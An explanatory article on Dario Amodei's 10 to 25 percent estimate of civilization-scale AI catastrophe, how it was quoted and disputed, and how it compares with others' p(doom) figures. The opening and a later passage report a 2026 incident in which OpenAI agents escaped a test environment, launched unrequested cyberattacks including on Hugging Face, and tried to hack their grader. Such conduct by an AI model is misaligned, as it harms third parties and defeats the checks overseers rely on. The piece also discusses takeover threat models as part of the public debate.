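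On 12 September 2026, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in a recent incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including on the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

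Under his plan, independent evaluators would first work inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian countries.

He insisted that pacing does not mean halting training, and he still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023. He wrote that it was unclear what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone much, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger.

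This argument is better than calling a pause extreme, but it is open to dispute. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment from existing models. A pause could also have given governments time to write rules and companies time to improve their security, neither of which requires a more capable model. And if the models of 2023 were like bacteria, Anthropic's need for the most capable models rested at that point mostly on what it hoped to learn from later ones.

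In the 2023 Bartlett interview, Amodei wanted a company to slow down only when a particular model turned out to be dangerous. He now wants the whole industry to slow down in advance, with outsiders checking. He still opposes a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in November 2026, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely.

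Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to the September essay. Other readers were more suspicious. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and thought slowing frontier AI development would protect the companies already leading it. He also reported that Hubinger, by then an alignment lead at Anthropic, had just estimated the risk at more than 10 percent within ten years.

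Karpf agreed that a commercial race was likely to produce the worst outcomes, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's November essay partly addressed this concern by proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself.

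## What did the 10 to 25 percent estimate mean, and how was it quoted and disputed?

Amodei's estimate covered harm from people misusing AI as well as from AI escaping control, and the catastrophe he described did not have to kill everyone. He gave no date for it. Many people who repeated the number over the next three years left out one or more of these points, and a few changed the number.

### The wording

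In October 2023 Newcomer quoted Amodei on the chance "that something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" and wrote that he "pegged" it at 10 to 25 percent. That word makes the estimate sound firmer than it was. Amodei said the chance "might be somewhere between" the two figures, according to the fuller quotation in ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations kept by a group that campaigns for limits on AI.

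Most quotations give only the number, but on the recording Amodei also explains what it covers. He combines the risk that a model itself goes wrong, the risk that people, organizations or countries misuse it or come into conflict over it, and the risk that society can't cope with it. He then gives a 75 to 90 percent chance that the technology will arrive and everything will go fine, or even very well. The chapter list can suggest that the estimate excludes misuse, because the producers started a separate chapter on misuse right after the one on probability.

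Amodei had given a similar figure at a conference in July 2023, when the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist about AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he guessed things would go really well, but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%", that they would go wrong.

Both of Amodei's answers left open exactly which outcomes would count, and he didn't say how much of his 10 to 25 percent was extinction. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people and brought down governments would surely be a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, but most of humanity would survive it. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to stay in power might also count, even if few people died.

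Amodei also gave no deadline, which matters just as much. A 25 percent risk spread evenly over ten years is about 2.8 percent a year. Spread over a century, it is about 0.3 percent a year, which would call for much less urgency. He also didn't say whether his estimate assumed that powerful AI would be built, though the way he described the good outcome suggests he more or less took for granted that it would be.

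Some hypothetical assumptions, none of them Amodei's, show how much these gaps can change the estimate. If half the risk came from misuse and half from loss of control, the chance of a catastrophe through loss of control would be 5 to 12.5 percent. If the 25 percent applied only once powerful AI exists, and powerful AI had an 80 percent chance of arriving, the overall risk would be 20 percent. If one in five of those catastrophes killed everyone, the chance of extinction would be 4 percent, or 2 percent through loss of control, assuming the same even split.

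### How people repeated it

On 7 October 2023, the day after the episode came out, Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show Doom Debates, posted that "Dario Amodei's P(doom) is 10–25%". The post replaced Amodei's description with a term that many readers take to mean extinction. Ten days later, Newcomer was more careful, quoting Amodei directly and noting that even on his estimate, a more boring future was the most likely.

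That December, Kevin Roose described p(doom) in The New York Times as a grim new metric in Silicon Valley, and the term reached many more people. On 17 September 2025, Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked Amodei on stage in Washington for his p(doom). Axios reported that Amodei, despite his dislike of the term, gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they would go "really, really well".

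This differs slightly from what he told Bartlett. It leaves out the lower end of the range, and "really, really badly" is vaguer than a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization. He probably just gave the top of his usual range, so the change doesn't show that he had become more worried. In June 2026 he told Emily Chang that he still saw a 10 to 25 percent chance of civilizational collapse, according to the summary published with the transcript of Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He added that Anthropic lowers this chance more than it raises it.

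In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, a line that ControlAI lists above his two estimates. This doesn't necessarily mean his estimate had risen. The estimate had no deadline, so he may think a catastrophe would come sooner without thinking it more likely.

Journalists supplied their own interpretations of Amodei's vague 2025 wording. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* describes the outcome as a "society-ending disaster" and compares the odds to a car with a one in four chance of exploding whenever its owner turns the key. That comparison is misleading because the driver faces the risk every time they start the car, whereas Amodei was estimating a single risk for the whole course of AI. Windows Central wrote of a 25 percent chance "of AI dooming us all", though Amodei hadn't said that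 everyone would die.

The number returned to the news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that no other human activity was as dangerous. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had defended the RSP on LessWrong three years earlier, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. On 9 September Axios published two articles that gave Amodei's view differently. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the 25 percent figure from the summit. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 25 percent for "a catastrophic outcome".

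According to the columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Amodei said in television interviews on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon. Coxon had written that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Unlike the Bartlett estimate, that statement specifies extinction and a date, but it gives no probability. Amodei's agreement therefore doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is by that date.

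In *P(doom)*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) described reading about Hubinger's estimate that week, looking up p(doom) on Wikipedia, and finding Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent. He took this to be the probability of "something bad happening". Within a year, writers had used much the same figure for the probability of society ending and of something bad happening.

As of December 2026, Wikipedia's table still gives Amodei's estimate as 10 to 25 percent, but it dates the estimate to 17 September 2025 and cites the Axios article about the summit. That article supports the date and the 25 percent figure, but not the 10 percent. An earlier version of the page cited Shapira's October 2023 post, so an editor probably updated the reference and kept the old range. Amodei did give that range, but in the October 2023 interview, almost two years before the date in the table.

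### Other people's numbers

In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers for the probability that advances in AI would lead to human extinction, or to similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent. A few high answers can raise the mean this far above the median. If nine people say 5 percent and one says 99 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 14.4 percent.

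Amodei's range is above the median and includes the mean. His estimate also covered a wider set of outcomes, since a catastrophe can be enormous without being permanent, and it had no 100-year limit. Someone who agreed with the typical researcher about extinction could still reach 10 percent on Amodei's definition.

The survey's wording also affected the answers. Other participants got a version of the question about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10 percent. Catastrophe from one cause can't be more likely than catastrophe from any cause, but naming the cause seems to have made it easier to imagine.

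| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | Extinction or similar permanent disempowerment within 100 years |
| Paul Christiano, April 2023 | About 50% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano, April 2023 | About 20% | Human extinction as a result of building powerful AI |
| Yoshua Bengio, July 2023 | About 20% | AI turns out catastrophic, through its own actions or people's |
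| Dario Amodei, October 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of human civilization, with no deadline |
| Geoffrey Hinton, August 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | Human extinction within ten years |

Christiano, who later led research at the US AI Safety Institute, appears twice because he answered two questions. People usually quote his 50 percent estimate, which makes him look far more pessimistic than Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, even though the two gave similar estimates for extinction.

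Comparing Hinton's 10 to 20 percent with Amodei's 10 to 25 percent is misleading in a similar way. Hinton's figure is slightly lower, but it covers only extinction, while Amodei's also includes civilization-scale catastrophes that leave survivors. Unless Amodei thinks nearly all such catastrophes would kill everyone, Hinton is more pessimistic. Hubinger is probably more pessimistic than Amodei too, because his figure covers only extinction within ten years.

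Bengio explained roughly how he reached his 20 percent estimate. He saw a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a greater than 50 percent chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25 percent, so the calculation only approximates his estimate. It still shows that his 20 percent allows for the possibility that such AI doesn't arrive soon. If Amodei's estimate assumed that powerful AI would arrive, the comparable figure is Bengio's "greater than 50 percent".

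Estimates also rise when the outcome is broader. Scribner reproduced results from a survey in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked experts how likely AI was to cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies carried on as they were. The experts put the chance at 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and 21 percent for cyberattacks and weapons. Those numbers are high for a five-year period, so either these experts were much more worried than most of the people in the table, or they had smaller disasters in mind.

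### Is the number too vague to use?

Isaac King argued in a January 2024 LessWrong post, *Stop talking about p(doom)*, that people should stop using the term. He thought it was ambiguous and that the jargon put off general readers. He also thought people often give a number to show that they belong to the group that takes AI risk seriously. King was writing about p(doom) in general, but everything he said about ambiguity applies to Amodei's estimate.

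Hinton made a different complaint in August 2026, when he told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", although he gives estimates himself. Weather forecasters can learn from thousands of forecasts how often it rains when they say 20 percent, but nobody can learn this way about the end of civilization. Amodei already considered a good outcome more likely than a bad one, so if AI turns out well, that won't show whether the right figure was 25 percent or 0.25 percent.

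The usual reply is that rough numbers can still guide decisions. Economists have found that even a small risk to humanity's existence would justify substantial spending on safety, so a government can decide whether to act without knowing if the risk is 10 or 25 percent, as long as it can tell whether the risk is closer to 10 percent or to one in a million. Amodei seems to think of his forecasts this way. When Chang asked about his prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, he said he had only meant to give an order of magnitude, and complained that people cut such statements down to three seconds of "doom is coming".

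King's argument is strong against rankings such as Wikipedia's table, where small differences mean nothing, but weaker against a single estimate with a stated outcome and deadline, such as Hubinger's. Amodei's estimate falls between these cases. It is good evidence that he considers the danger large, but poor evidence of which danger he means or when he expects it.

### Too low, or far too high?

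Eliezer Yudkowsky puts his p(doom) above 95 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, put his at 70 to 80 percent in April 2025. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that his was below 0.01 percent, and that AI was less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid. None of the three was responding to Amodei, but if any of them is right, Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent is far off.

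They disagree mainly about what very capable AI would be like. Yudkowsky argues that training can't reliably give a system the aims its developers want, and that a system much smarter than people would have no reason to leave them alive if its aims were even slightly off. He thinks developers would get only one attempt, because the first serious failure would kill the people who might have learned from it. Kokotajlo worries particularly about competition, which he expects will lead companies to hand AI research over to AI before they know how to make it trustworthy.

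LeCun doesn't think that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, or that language models will lead to human-level AI. He expects engineers to make AI safe as they made aircraft safe, by improving one design after another. In 2026 he called any estimate a wild guess, though he still judged doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Events have made LeCun's position harder to hold. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 first escaped from a closed test environment, as Olson noted. They didn't need a wish to dominate anyone, because breaking into other computers helped them with their task. People worried about loss of control had predicted this. But the attack was very far from a catastrophe for civilization, and OpenAI's engineers were able to study it afterward, which is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view that humanity gets only one attempt. He would reply that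 a weak system's failure is little evidence of what the first failure by a strong one would be like.

Amodei's range makes sense for someone who takes the arguments about loss of control seriously but expects developers to find and fix most problems in time. Nobody can calculate how likely they are to succeed, so a person who shared his general outlook could just as reasonably have said 5 percent or 40 percent.

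Ronacher objected that the estimate was about the wrong danger, a different complaint from its being too high. He doubted that AI would cause extinction even if nobody slowed down, and worried almost entirely about what it does to people while a few companies control it.

### The charge of marketing

Andrew Ng, who led Baidu's AI research when Amodei worked there, questioned the motives of people who give such warnings in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch. He argued that a company can use fear of AI to push for rules that burden its competitors. It can also use that fear to impress investors, since a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Warnings also attract attention easily and help a company present itself as the safe alternative. Ng described a less calculating process too, in which people get praise for a mild warning, make a stronger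 one, and then feel obliged to stay consistent.

He didn't mention Amodei or the Bartlett interview. He also wrote that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, which is why he prefers to argue about policies. People who cite him as proof that Amodei's estimate was a sales pitch are claiming more than he did.

In Bloomberg Originals' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), Amodei replied to critics such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that his warnings were a call for society to respond, not doom marketing. Fortune (2026) reported that, two months later, he denied that he was to blame for the public's sense of doom about AI but accepted that there was a problem of trust.

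Others have defended the warnings with better evidence than Amodei's own word. David Krueger, the machine learning professor who had criticized Hubinger's case for RSPs, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" that the warnings were a corporate publicity stunt. He pointed out that these concerns are decades older than OpenAI and Anthropic, though he allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products (his testimony is available on openparliament.ca). The heads of most of the largest technology companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, have played down the risk of extinction. This also counts against the marketing theory, because they sell AI too and would have had the same reason to talk up the risk.

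A narrower version of the theory could still be true. Anthropic markets itself as the careful company, so warnings may help it more than they would help Microsoft. When Hubinger gave his estimate in September 2026, Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. According to Axios, people widely saw his post as either a terrible communications mistake or deliberate fear marketing. These conflicting interpretations suggest that it is hard to tell whether such statements help the company.

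The timing of the October 2023 episode was also suspicious, because it came out less than two weeks after Amazon announced its investment in Anthropic. But Amodei probably believes the number, since he gave nearly the same odds in July, before that announcement, and has kept to them since. Neither his sincerity nor a commercial motive would settle whether the number is right.
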